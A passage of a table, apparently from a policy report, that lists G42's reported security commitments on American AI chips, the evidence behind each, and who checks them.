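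| Meet the standards in the Microsoft agreement | Its subjects and a few reported terms, but no full text | Microsoft; Defense Department contractors, whose findings are not public |
| Match American commercial security | Visitors found nothing to contradict the claim at one 21-megawatt site | The CSIS authors, on a hosted tour |
| Keep American chips in the Regulated Technology Environment | The State Department called it operational in April 2026; no published tests | American officials, to an unknown extent |
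| Give American officials a live view of chips and users | An announced intention, then a reported pilot; no results | Nobody named |
| Maintain safeguards after the July 2026 rule | A company statement | Nobody named |
| Become a US company, as Emirati officials reportedly promised | Exploratory talks about a majority sale; no agreed definition | BIS, if G42 seeks to keep its approval after 6 April 2027 |
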